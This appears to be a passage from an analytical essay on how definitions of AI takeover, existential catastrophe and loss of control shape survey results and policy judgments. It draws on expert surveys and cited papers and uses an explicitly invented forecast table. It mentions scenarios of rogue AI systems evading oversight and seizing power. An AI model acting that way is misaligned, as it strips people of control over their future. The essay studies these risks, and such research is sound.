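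Greenblatt said in the same exchange that he counted humanity's chosen successors as human, even if they weren't biological. He suggested asking whether the AIs in control were never meant to be successors, or were meant to be but turned out to be misaligned in important ways. One sign of misalignment would be that the people who appointed them later wished they had kept control. He called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex. The definition would also be hard to apply to the chosen ending, because nobody would be left to regret the appointment.

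Josh Rosenberg, who led the project, replied that the team had first wanted something closer to Ord's idea of lost potential, but couldn't write satisfactory rules for deciding when it had happened. They had also found "AI takeover" difficult to define for a forecasting question. This is a fair defence of counting people and dollars, although a condition that must last a million years can't really be checked either.

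Catastrophes are still usually defined by death toll. In the institute's 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant at least 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years, as its research director explains in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent, while superforecasters put them at 9 and 1 per cent. The institute again used a 10 per cent threshold for AI-caused catastrophe in spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by the Greek news site Insider.gr.

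### Surveys that leave the word open

AI Impacts counts "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" alongside extinction. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the version of the question quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

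The latest round collected answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median on the same general question had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3. About one in ten of those invited responded, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the median only just reached 10. Because people like round numbers, a slightly different sample could have produced a noticeably lower median. The much smaller change in the mean is probably a better guide to how far opinion moved.

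Neither the 2023 wording nor Portfolio's description of the later question mentions emulations or enhanced people. "The human species" suggests a biological reading, under which power held by digital people doesn't count as power kept by the species. But the disempowerment must also be "similarly" severe to extinction, and respondents have to decide what that means. Someone with the invented beliefs might count only armed seizure and the chosen ending, and answer 15 per cent. Another person with the same beliefs might consider any permanent loss of power by biological humans severe enough, treat emulation as an AI advance, and answer 65 per cent. That total would still exclude engineered successors, because AI didn't cause them.

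*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of the question before the event. The paper attributes much of the gap from the original survey to who chose to attend, but also notes the later date, different answer options and an added phrase about "unimpeded" development. Even small changes in wording make it hard to tell how much of a gap is due to disagreement.

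Experts can also set the bar much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave these examples of catastrophic harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. A very destructive hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. But the example of civilisation-scale harm might cover a peaceful handover that a death count would miss. The study did not directly include harm to AI systems, so a respondent who classed emulations as AIs could leave out most of the victims of an emulation coup.

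### Losing control to someone, or to nobody

Official texts more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments support, uses it to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report's scenarios involve systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

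That wording doesn't mention emulations or enhanced people either, and it works well as long as "AI systems" and "anyone" are separate groups. If an emulation is an AI system, a peaceful city of free emulated citizens counts as a loss of control because nobody controls them. If an emulation counts as "anyone", AIs that obey an emulated dictator remain under control. A law-abiding AI majority also fits the wording, whereas Carlsmith's 2025 account would exclude it if those AIs never went rogue.

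Chin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking who has lost control and at what level. They say any biological, social or partly mechanical actor that can set goals can have control, so an emulated person could have it and lose it. They also argue that humans can lose control without AIs gaining any. If an AI error disrupted food deliveries and a town could no longer feed itself, its people would have lost control of something important, but nobody would have taken over.

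Their definition of "loss of control" includes much more than the usual disasters, and they say the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. A survey that asked for its probability under this definition could reasonably get answers near 100 per cent. It would be more informative to ask whether people in 2100 will still be able to, say, remove a national government or change what their farms produce.

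*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a narrower idea, permanent human disempowerment. This requires humanity to lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. People might be healthy and prosperous throughout. Handing a decision to an AI doesn't count as long as people can still challenge it, replace the AI or change the rules. A benevolent AI government that people could never remove would therefore be an existential catastrophe, but one they could vote out after ten years would not.

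*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reaches nearly the opposite verdict. It counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as existential risks, where loss of autonomy means that humans can no longer make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. AI political control alone doesn't count if people remain fairly free in their own lives, so a kind AI government that let people marry, work and travel as they wished would be excluded. Cappelen and colleagues say the choice of terms makes no substantive difference to their arguments, but they note that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. Most of the difference in the invented forecast comes from this kind of choice about definitions.

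Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and assume that in the dangerous scenarios they study, this would end the relevant prospects for humanity's future. They accept that an assessment in which successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and reclassify the outcomes. Humans might then be extinct by the biological definition while humanity's future continued through engineered successors.

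In nearly every forecast of permanent loss, failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If AIs governed from 2060 until 2100, a forecasting organisation could confirm that AIs were in charge but not that they would stay in charge. It would need separate evidence that people had no realistic way to regain control, such as a constitution they couldn't amend or AI armies they couldn't refuse to fund.

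### What each definition favours in practice

A definition affects which results look like success, but it doesn't determine which policies work. The next table shows the invented forecast with four invented changes, made one at a time, and with engineered successors counted as a new species.

| Change | Biology test | Carlsmith | Christiano | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
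| AI rights move 5 points from armed seizure to lawful AI majority | 70% | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Emulation research moves 10 points from lawful AI majority to emulation majority | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Enhancement moves 5 points from armed seizure to engineered successors | 70% | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Reversible decisions move 5 points each from lawful AI majority and kind AI government to none of these | 60% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

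Giving AIs rights halves the risk under Greenblatt's 2025 definition. It leaves the risk unchanged under the other definitions, even though it replaces wars with elections, so someone who judged the policy by Carlsmith's total could wrongly conclude that it had failed. Supporters of AI rights would do better to say how many violent takeovers they expect to prevent and how many lawful ones to encourage.

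Emulation research looks promising to anyone who accepts emulations as human, but useless to a strict defender of the biology test. If 3 of the 10 points went to emulation coup instead of emulation majority, the totals for Carlsmith and Greenblatt wouldn't change, but Barnett's total for force would rise from 15 to 18 per cent. A funder who looked only at takeover estimates could overestimate the research's benefit, because they wouldn't notice that it had made tyranny more likely. The case for funding it should therefore include an estimate of that danger, and probably money for computer security that could reduce it.

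The biology test creates a similar problem for enhancement. If smarter people prevent an armed seizure and their descendants become a new species, the total stays at 70 per cent. If the descendants are still human, it falls from 65 to 60 per cent. For someone who defends the test, the value of enhancement therefore depends on how far it goes, which is one reason to prefer modest changes. Under the other definitions, enhanced people can never count as AIs, so they are dangerous only if they do something harmful themselves.

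Training AIs to care about people would look most useful under Christiano's definition. If it moved 10 percentage points of probability from lawful AI majority to kind AI government, his total would fall from 30 to 20 per cent, while the totals under the other three definitions would not change. A laboratory that used Carlsmith's takeover figure as its only target would have no reason to prefer a kind AI government to an indifferent one, which Carlsmith presumably did not intend.

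Keeping decisions reversible lowers three of the four totals. It doesn't affect Greenblatt's total in this example because it changes only peaceful transfers. If the same measures also made it easier to shut down a rogue AI, his total would fall too. Supporters of different definitions can therefore often support reversibility for their own reasons. But someone who thinks a kind AI government would be far better than any human one may consider it dangerous to let voters remove that government, since they could do so at the wrong moment because they were frightened or misled.

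Reversibility also requires more than a contract clause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish formal authority from effective influence, and people can keep the authority while losing the influence. A city that lets AIs run its water supply may have the legal right to take it back but nobody left who knows how. It could keep a few engineers in practice by having them run the system without AI for one week each year. That would cost money, and a city that didn't do it could charge its residents less for water.
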